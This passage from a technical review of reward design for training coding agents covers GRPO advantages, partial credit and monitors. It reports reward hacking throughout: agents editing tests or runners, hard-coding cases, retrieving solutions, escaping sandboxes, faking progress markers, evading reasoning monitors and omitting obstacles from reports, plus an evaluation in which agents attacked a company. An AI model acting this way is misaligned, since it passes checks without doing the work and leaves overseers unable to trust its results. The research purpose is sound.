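METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This rate seems low compared with the one in OpenAI's audit, but the sample is too small to be sure, since one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

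Maintainers' decisions are imperfect evidence too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In most of the fixes, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests would not meet the two-stage rule, so training tasks are held to a stricter standard in this respect than changes in ordinary review.

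Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, provide less direct evidence about the value of test results. They trained models called critics to predict whether an agent's work would succeed. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts, with test results as labels, were close to useless at predicting outcomes in real use, such as whether the agent's code survived into the final version. Given one success and one failure, they ranked the success higher only 45% to 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The use of test results as labels may not be the only cause, because the critics were also trained on tasks the agent did alone and then applied to conversations with users. Still, a developer cannot assume that the features that distinguish passes from failures on a benchmark also identify useful work.

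### Flaws in training tasks

A flaw in a benchmark task distorts a published score, but the same flaw in a training task changes the model's weights. The percentages from the audits do not apply to training sets, because engineers had already screened SWE-bench Verified and the auditors concentrated on suspicious tasks. However, training tasks have flaws for the same reason, which is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution to the issue. A training set of 800,000 tasks is also too large for engineers to review by hand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include vague descriptions and tests that do not match the descriptions.

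The effect on an update depends on the flaw in the tests. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task whose tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention. Four attempts repair the bug, but only one of them uses that name. Under GRPO, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65. The other three correct repairs receive −0.38, the same as the four failures, so the policy learns to guess names. If no attempt guesses the name, all eight earn 0 and only computing time is wasted. A lenient test can do more damage, because it rewards every incomplete repair, such as B, that passes.

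*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge built to filter out bad tasks. The judge is an agent that reads the task description, explores the repository, runs commands and inspects the tests. It then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them, and several runs vote on the verdict. The paper compares these verdicts with those of human annotators. In the table, precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that the annotators also approved, and recall is the share of annotator-approved tasks that the judge also approved.

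| Judge (three votes each) | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Tests match instructions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max with worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the official fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge recognizes clear instructions well, but matching tests to instructions is harder because it has to infer from the code which behaviour the tests cover. Even when the judge can consult the official fix, about a quarter of the tasks it approves have mismatched tests, according to the annotators. The percentages suggest that the benchmark contains only 47 well-matched tasks. If so, one task changes the recall by about two points, and the smaller differences between the judges mean little.

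An imperfect filter can still help. The team trained an internal Qwen model with and without the filter, and the filtered version did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro should affect both versions similarly, so the comparison is still informative even if the absolute scores are not. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so a task with no passes may be broken rather than difficult.

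### When every attempt scores the same

Even a perfect final test provides little information. It gives B the same 0 as D, a problem that partial credit tries to solve, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If each of N attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

P(all the same) = pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
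|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% |

The figures are symmetrical, so a task the policy passes 90% of the time is as wasteful as one it passes 10% of the time. For agents, this waste uses a lot of compute because each attempt can be long. Attempts in the Orchard dataset average 47.5 turns, so eight uninformative attempts of that length would take 380 turns.

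Peng and colleagues respond with a method called Balanced Adaptive Rollout. They first run the model eight times on each candidate task and keep only the tasks it passes one to four times, which leaves about 2,000. During training, the method generates attempts in batches, sorts them into passes and failures, and stops as soon as it can form a group of eight with three to five passes. Within each set, it prefers short attempts that ended normally. If 16 attempts don't produce such a group, the method accepts a less balanced one. A final filter replaces groups that still contain no usable signal with groups from other tasks.

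In the reported settings, the batch size is also 16, so the method generates all 16 attempts in parallel and then selects eight. It therefore can't save computing time by stopping early, and its benefit comes entirely from the selection. For a task with a 25% pass rate, 16 attempts contain enough passes for a balanced group about 80% of the time. At a 10% pass rate, this falls to 21%, but generating 16 attempts instead of eight still raises the chance of at least one pass from 57% to 81%.

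Selection also changes the size of the updates. If three of 16 attempts pass, ordinary GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +2.08 and each failure an advantage of −0.48. Keeping the three passes and only five of the failures changes these to +1.29 and −0.77. Rare passes then get less weight, and each remaining failure gets more. The lower weight on passes limits the damage when one of them is a lucky shortcut.

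The benefit of balancing alone is uncertain. Reinforcement learning raised one Orchard model from 64.3% to 67.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but that stage used both balanced groups and tasks selected by pass rate. Peng and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO did as well as the balanced version, with fewer attempts, once they added token-by-token guidance from a larger teacher model. No sampling method can help when the tests reject every correct solution. All 16 attempts then fail, and allowing more attempts only gives the policy more chances to pass by accident.

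## Passing the final tests without doing the task

Some attempts pass only because the tests are too lenient. In others, the agent takes a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the task. It might change the tests, or the program that runs them, so that its work passes. It might also write code that gives the right output only for the tested cases, or find and copy the published solution.

In Attempt C, the agent searched for the answers and wrote code that fits only the known cases. If it had copied the official repair instead, the parser would have worked, and a user who only wanted the bug fixed might not have minded. Copying would still be a problem in training, because the update would reinforce looking for the answer, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

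### How often Qwen's agent took shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* gives figures for these behaviours in Qwen-Turbo's attempts. To block some obvious shortcuts, the team had already removed changes made after the original pull request from each repository's history, since they could reveal the fix, and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then examined the agent's attempts at the training tasks, and 59.99% of these attempts passed the tests.

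| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts | Correlation with passing (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |
| Changing the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −0.023 |
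| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +0.010 |

The last column is a correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether an attempt showed the behaviour and whether it passed. It lies between −1 and +1 and equals

φ = (p₁ − p₀) × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the pass rates with and without the behaviour, q is the share of attempts that show it, and p is the overall pass rate. Attempts that retrieved the solution passed 72.3% of the time, and the others about 59.4%. This 13-point gap produces a correlation of only 0.054 because so few attempts retrieved a solution. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to how much a shortcut helps the attempts that use it.

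Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with a higher pass rate. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the advantage of the other shortcuts. That is plausible, but all of these attempts took place after the precautions, so the figures don't include an earlier period for comparison. Agents may also change tests mainly when an honest repair is going badly. The low pass rates would then partly reflect harder tasks, and the shortcut could still have helped.

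A shortcut can be a problem even when attempts that use it pass less often than average. About half of the attempts that fitted their code to visible tests passed, and the behaviour was so common that it accounted for roughly a quarter of all passes. Each of these passes earned full reward from the tests. Attempts that retrieved the finished solution made up only about 5% of passes.

### Training with a monitor of the whole attempt

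The tests check only the finished files, not how the agent produced them. The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that compares the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. The record includes the agent's commands, its network accesses, the files it opened or edited, and the final patch. Each entry on the list specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it suggests, and the response.

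If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on its tokens reduces the reward for the shortcut. Attempt C's search through the repository's history could trigger such a penalty. If the penalty cancelled all of C's reward, the update would discourage C and reinforce A more strongly, just as it would if the tests rejected C.

The list grows during training. Periodically, the team samples attempts from the current model, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent reviews them for new shortcuts, and recurring patterns go on the list for the next round.

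The team compared training with and without the monitor on three sets of software repairs. A hacked pass is an attempt that passes the tests and triggers the monitor, while a clean pass is one that passes the tests without triggering it. The last column adds the two. Each cell gives the figure without the monitor first, then the figure with it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
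|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

Without the monitor, more than half of the passes on SWE-bench Verified were hacked. The training curves suggest that shortcuts displaced real solutions, because the clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training while the overall pass rate could stay high. This drop did not occur with the monitor, but the overall pass rate was 7.7 points lower on average, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts.

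The main weakness of this experiment is that the monitor used in training is also used to determine which passes count as clean. A pass that uses a shortcut the monitor misses counts as clean, and training discourages only the shortcuts it catches, so the policy could have moved to shortcuts it misses. For this shift to explain the entire 20-point rise in clean passes, the monitor would have to be catching only about 3% of hacked passes. That seems unlikely because a reviewing agent keeps searching for new patterns, but a smaller shift could easily go unnoticed. A second monitor not used in training would give a better estimate.

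Clean passes rose because the share of attempts that the monitor flagged fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, so the rise also does not show that the monitored model is better at repairing software. Among unflagged attempts, about 65% passed after ordinary training and about 61% after monitored training. This comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, because the other model may have taken shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, leaving easier ones among its unflagged attempts.

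### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Researchers can measure hacking without a monitor by making honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the other, the suite contains both the correct test and a contradictory copy. For the repair tasks, they kept only changes that made both the official fix and the untouched code fail.

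The agent was told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they conflicted with the description. A pass therefore means the agent's program violates the description or the agent changed the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the programming problems with one wrong value.

The models also used different methods on the contradictory repair tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their successful shortcuts. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote special cases for the tests, changed how the program compares values, or made it give different results when called again. Protecting the test files would therefore prevent most of the shortcuts used by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but fewer of those used by GPT-5 and o3.

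Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated less when the original task was harder. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated program even if it is only trying to pass the tests. Choosing easier training tasks may therefore not reduce hacking.

These rates measure how often agents cheat when they have no honest way to pass, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. But flawed tests, like those in the SWE-bench audits, can also make a task impossible by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which some of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than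 to steal the answers.

Newer models have lower hack rates in some tests. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It gives the model a hack rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested still newer models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that models from those two companies took the first seven places.

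The two sets of figures come from different tests, so the drop from 37.5% to 4.1% does not measure progress between Claude models. Gray Swan found large differences between models, but its 25 scenarios can cover only a small range of shortcuts. A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. These omissions are a separate problem from hacking tests, but they make an agent's own account less useful for detecting hacks.

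### Effects on other behaviour

A model that learns to hack tests might also misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that develops from training on a narrow task. Anthropic's study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) links it to hacking in the kind of training that developers use for their products.

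A year later, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found milder side effects in a smaller model. They tested whether training a model to have a good character protects it when later training rewards bad behaviour. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, to follow a written constitution whose rules included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained the original model and two character-trained versions in coding environments where hacking earned reward.

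The original model's hack rate on ImpossibleBench's programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Their hack rate was no lower when about a quarter of the training consisted of single conversational questions on which a judge rewarded them for following the constitution. What they learned from these questions did not carry over to long coding tasks.

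The hacking spread only weakly to other kinds of tasks. In the School of Reward Hacks tasks, the model writes short texts and is told a flawed scoring rule, such as points for words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. The original model already exploited such rules often, and the coding training increased this only slightly. Even after the coding training, the character-trained models exploited the rules about half as often as the original model, so their earlier training still had some effect outside the situations in which hacking earned reward.

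Changes in other misconduct were also small. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in an agent test, but extreme misconduct stayed close to zero. One character-trained model lied more often on an honesty test, but lying also increased after training on ordinary bug fixes that nobody had deliberately made hackable, so the hacking may not have caused it.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. The behaviour stayed fairly narrow. In the original model, it spread somewhat to requests written as code but hardly at all to plain requests.

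Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In the example that gives the paper its title, a model reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Good character training may therefore change how a model justifies a rewarded behaviour without preventing it.

It is unclear whether the side effects would be as mild in other models, because the experiments used a single small model and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Khursheed and colleagues also cite work by Jose and Stastny (2026), in which models that learned to hack became misaligned even after training on documents that described hacking as acceptable. The studies show that learning to hack can lead to other misconduct, but not that it always does.

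### How well the defences work

Hiding the tests had the largest effect in ImpossibleBench, reducing passes on the altered repair tasks to almost zero. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, since an agent that cannot see a test that contradicts the description can hardly guess which wrong answer would pass. In ordinary training, the expected answers may be available elsewhere, as they were in attempt C. Agents also solve fewer of the original tasks when they cannot consult the tests.

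Letting agents read the tests but not change them restores that performance. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it does not prevent an agent from writing code that works only for the cases in the tests. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%.

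Isolation limits what the agent can reach. After the Qwen team took such precautions, attempts that searched the history no longer had an unusually high pass rate. But some agents still retrieved finished solutions, and those attempts had the highest pass rate of any group. Isolation also fails if the agent can leave its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it works.

Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These rates are relevant to test hacking, though they don't measure it, because answers stored outside a sandbox are safe only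 if the agent stays inside. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Monitoring can catch shortcuts that isolation and hidden tests do not prevent. The fall in hacked passes from 28.57% to 0.56% is the strongest result for any defence used during training, although it relies on the monitor's own verdicts. ImpossibleBench offers a way to test monitors in general, because every pass on an altered task is known to be a shortcut. Two Claude models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on the programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent kept an outdated setting that the task had asked it to replace, and justified this as "backward compatibility".

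Khursheed and colleagues found a similar difference. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on 2% of honest attempts. The monitors caught most hacks on the programming problems, but on the repair tasks they caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. This is probably because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to recognize.

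A monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions catches far more hacks than one that reads only the actions, according to Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Khursheed and colleagues cite. But the same research found that training a model against such a monitor teaches it to hide its intentions. thezvi quotes a related warning from OpenAI that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A developer who uses a monitor to set rewards therefore needs another way to check whether the monitor still works.

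Explicit instructions are the easiest defence to add, but their effect varies widely. The table shows cheating rates on ImpossibleBench tasks with contradictory tests. The strict instructions told the agent to stop if it found flawed tests. The option to stop also gave the agent a way to end the attempt and ask for human help.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
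| Strict instead of loose instructions | Programming problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | Repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the programming problems but had little effect on the repairs, which are closer to an agent's usual work. On the repairs, the option to stop worked much better for the two OpenAI models but had a far smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The effect of instructions also varies among later models. *Reward Hacking* reports that telling Claude Mythos Preview not to hack reduced its hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6, a similar instruction lowered the rate on coding problems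 from 45.0% to 37.5%, but on impossible tasks with a graphical interface the rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

Instructions also do not change the reward during training. If the task had forbidden stored answers and the agent in C had used them anyway, the tests would still have given C a reward of 1, and the update would have reinforced ignoring the instruction. The option to stop has a similar problem, because an agent that correctly reports a broken task fails the tests, just as D did when it asked a question. Whenever another attempt at the same task passes the tests by using a shortcut, GRPO gives the honest report a negative advantage. Unless the developer adds a reward for such reports, training can make the agent less likely to use the option.

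## Tests run along the way

Under an all-or-nothing rule, B gets the same 0 as D, even though B's repair misses only one case. Incremental tests give credit for partial work like this, and they come in three forms. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests that pass when the suite is run once, after the agent has finished. Some verifiers instead rerun the whole suite after every turn and score each version of the program. Milestone checks test whether the agent has reached a sub-goal, such as a script that reproduces the bug, and don't have to test the finished program. A pass-rate reward is still an outcome reward, while reruns and milestone checks are process rewards because they can credit single steps.

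### The share of tests that pass

Suppose a task has K tests, and sₖ is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass-rate reward is

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

| Attempt | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.69 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | +0.34 |
| C | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.69 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.72 |

The update now reinforces both B's correct diagnosis of the bug and its flawed edit, because GRPO applies one advantage to the entire attempt. C still gets the same advantage as A, since both programs pass every test. D gets a reward of 0.3 for three tests that passed before the agent did anything.

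Pass rates matter most when no attempt passes every test. In a group containing only attempts B and D, all-or-nothing reward gives no signal, while pass rates give B an advantage of +1 and D an advantage of −1 because B passes more tests.

### A controlled comparison

In May 2026, Li and colleagues compared the two rewards. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 self-contained programming problems. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem. Paired runs differed only in the reward. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison on one of them with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

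The table gives results on 403 test problems. Each cell shows the figure for all-or-nothing reward first, then the figure for pass-rate reward.

| Model and algorithm | Solved in one try | Solved in at least one of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% → 40.9% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% → 40.8% | 58.8% → 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% → 44.2% | 59.1% → 56.8% |
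| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% → 22.8% | 30.5% → 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster from pass rates at first, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. With 16 tries, pass-rate training scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons. That gap is only seven to nine problems, and all four comparisons use the same test set, so this is modest evidence that pass rates do harm. There is stronger evidence that they bring no reliable gain.

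The early lead was weaker under RLOO, probably because GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose three attempts pass five of ten tests and a fourth passes six. GRPO gives the fourth attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give the only complete solution among four under all-or-nothing reward. RLOO gives it only +0.1.

Pass rates also did not help the DeepSeek model solve a new set of problems. The two versions had different results on only 97 of the 3,521 training problems, and each solved about half of those.

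Li and colleagues then tried two refinements on the same model. One gave more weight to hard tests, and the other used pass rates for the first 256 updates and all-or-nothing reward after that. These versions solved 40.4% and 40.6% of the test problems in one try, no better than the 40.6% for all-or-nothing reward alone.

### Partial solutions that lead nowhere

Li and colleagues found that 77.5% of the groups whose attempts did not all earn the same reward contained at least three different pass rates. They therefore ruled out one reason pass rates might add little, which is that programs usually pass or fail all of a problem's tests together. Their explanation is instead that a higher pass rate often does not mean a program is closer to being correct.

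To test this, the researchers took an early version of the model and 392 problems on which none of its 16 attempts passed every test. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, supplied a correct program for each problem. One small pass-rate update barely changed the probability of the correct program, but the probability rose noticeably when the researchers added a rewritten version of that program to the group. Updates from single failed attempts often had opposite effects, with some raising the probability of the correct program and others lowering it.

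In one of these problems, the program must find, for each cell of a grid, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the cells together and then divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another attempt used a better method but made a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate update therefore encouraged the method that was too slow to pass every test and discouraged the attempt that needed only a small correction.

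DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed attempts into those that were nearly correct and those with a wrong approach. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one attempt with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct attempt had a negative one.

This figure may overstate the problem, because a group of 16 attempts counts even if it contains only one of each kind. Among the 318 groups with both kinds, the best wrong approach outscored the best nearly correct attempt in 116 (36.5%). In the other 202, the nearly correct attempt scored higher or the two tied. Both analyses also treat one reference program as the goal, so they would count an attempt that uses a different algorithm as a step in the wrong direction, even though it could be close to another correct solution.

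### Weighting the tests by difficulty

Partial credit worked better in *Beyond Binary* (January 2026), in which Wang, Liu and colleagues propose VeRPO, a method that addresses the fact that most tests are easy. They trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the TACO collection. For 53% of TACO's problems, the model already passed more than nine in ten of the tests over 80% of the time. An attempt can then beat the group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without any progress on the hard ones.

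VeRPO gives test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ)

Here ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and α determines how strongly the method favours hard tests. N(ρⱼ) is an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by N stops easy tests from dominating the reward just because there are many of them.

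In the date-parsing task, all four attempts pass the three regression tests. A, B and C pass six more, and only A and C pass the tenth. Suppose each of these three sets has a total weight of 1, and difficulty has no further effect. A and C then score 3, B scores 2 and D scores 1. The mean is 2.25, so B is now slightly below average, because the one test it fails counts as much as the six it repaired. C still ties with A, as it would under any weighting, because both pass the same tests.

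VeRPO adds this partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward for the whole attempt. In its multi-turn version, the model writes a program, receives the test results and tries again, up to four times. The verifier scores each turn's program against the average of all programs in the group, and the all-or-nothing reward shrinks with every extra turn. Partial credit from later turns does not count towards earlier ones, so the model is not rewarded for delaying a full solution to collect more of it. The drawback is that a turn that makes the program worse but reveals the cause of a bug gets no partial credit for the discovery.

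Compared with all-or-nothing GRPO, VeRPO raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.26 points with one turn and by 3.12 points with up to four turns. Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately in the multi-turn setting. The table gives the average over the five benchmarks they used for these tests, and the result on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Codeforces |
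|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (GRPO) | 51.5% | 31.6% |
| All-or-nothing, shrinking with each turn | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Plain pass rate alone | 50.7% | 29.4% |
| Difficulty weights alone, ignoring the number of similar tests | 51.7% | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's partial credit alone | 53.7% | 37.6% |
| Plain pass rate plus the shrinking reward | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Full VeRPO | 55.0% | 40.4% |

The version that only shrinks the reward with each turn, without any partial credit, achieves about a third of the improvement on Codeforces. Adding plain pass rates to that version raises the average by about half a point, while adding VeRPO's weighted credit raises it by about 2.4 points.

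In both studies, plain pass rates used alone did not reliably beat all-or-nothing reward. The studies differ on whether better weights can help. Li and colleagues based their difficulty weights on the results of several other models and did not correct for the number of easy tests. VeRPO's weights change with the model being trained and include that correction, and VeRPO also gives a separate reward for a complete solution. Li and colleagues tested only single-turn programming, where VeRPO's advantage is small. Testing VeRPO's weights in their set-up would show whether the difference comes from the weighting or the extra turns.

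Neither study trained agents to edit a repository. One dataset that Li and colleagues used has about 100 tests per problem, so correcting for redundant tests may matter less in a task with only ten. Showing the agent test results after every turn makes hard-coding easier, as *ImpossibleBench* found when agents could submit several times.

### Reward for a program that merely runs

A reward can also give partial credit for much less than passing a test. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained models to write code in less common programming languages, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. In two experimental runs on Lua, they gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but produced a wrong output.

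The model learned to collect the smaller reward. It often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". This strategy makes sense for a weak programmer. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, whereas printing "0" always earns 0.2.

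On held-out contest problems, the two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on full solutions only. On a second benchmark they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The second difference may be partly noise, because two repeat runs without partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6%, but the first is harder to attribute to noise.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and the model tended to hard-code the answers. They went back to all-or-nothing reward, which worked even when the model initially solved as few as 0.09% of the training problems. With 128 attempts per update, that is about one success every nine updates. Sparse reward can therefore be enough if the occasional success is a real solution and attempts take little compute.

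### Stages of a machine-learning project

Attempts take more computation when the agent has to train a machine-learning model each time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The agent writes a program to load the data, build and train a model, and save predictions for a grader to score.

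A program gets no score if it cannot open the data or saves its predictions in the wrong place. Even loading a set of images is difficult for a small model. If the final score is the only reward, training may settle on a solution that avoids the hard part. In a task about finding the words that express a tweet's sentiment, the agent stopped training models. Instead, it coded the grader's formula for comparing phrases and searched the test input for the phrase that scored best.

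Yang and her co-authors gave credit for five stages: importing the software libraries, loading the data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data. A program that reaches none of them earns −10, and each stage reached adds 0.1. A valid submission earns the grader's score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

A frozen copy of the original Qwen model inserts print statements into the agent's program, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. Another program then detects the stages by searching the output for these markers. The copy must stay frozen and separate from the agent, because an agent that placed its own markers could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

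This protection is incomplete. An agent that happened to print the expected words itself could also earn the credit, because the search covers only the output. A random code in each marker, chosen after the agent has written its program, would close this gap. A marker also shows only that the program reached a certain line, which is little evidence of how well it did the earlier work.

The stage rewards are small, which limits the damage from faking them. Faking all five stages would raise the reward from −10 to −9.5, while a valid submission raises it by about 10. A 5% chance of a valid submission adds as much expected reward as faking all five stages. In the Lua experiment, the corresponding threshold was 20%. The scale still needs to be checked for each task. On one task where a lower score is better, the untrained model had an average loss of 11.48. With the sign reversed, the reward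 would be −11.48, lower than the −10 for total failure.

Yang and colleagues show that average scores on three example tasks, not counting stage credit itself, rose faster with stage credit. On an image task, one of the runs without it never produced a valid submission. These results support using stage credit when a model rarely finishes, but three tasks are too few to estimate how much it usually helps.

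### Stages with formal conditions

A software repair can take many routes, so its stages are harder to list in advance than the five stages of a data-science program. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its own plan after exploring the task. A language model translates the plan into Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each stage gets a precondition that must hold when the agent starts it and a postcondition that must hold when the agent finishes it. Another call to a language model assigns each step of the attempt to a stage.

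The system adds the stage rewards to an outcome reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure. In a successful attempt, steps get 1.5 if their stage met its postcondition and 0.5 if it did not. In a failed attempt, they get −0.8 if it did and −1.2 if it did not. Every step in a successful attempt therefore gets a higher reward than any step in a failed one. GRPO compares each step only with steps from the same stage in other attempts.

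The stage rewards apply only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. Under the ten tests, two of the four attempts, A to D, succeed, so every step would earn 1 or −1. If every attempt had failed, B could earn −0.8 for its correct diagnosis while attempts with a wrong diagnosis earned −1.2. B's diagnosis would then get a positive advantage even though its repair failed.

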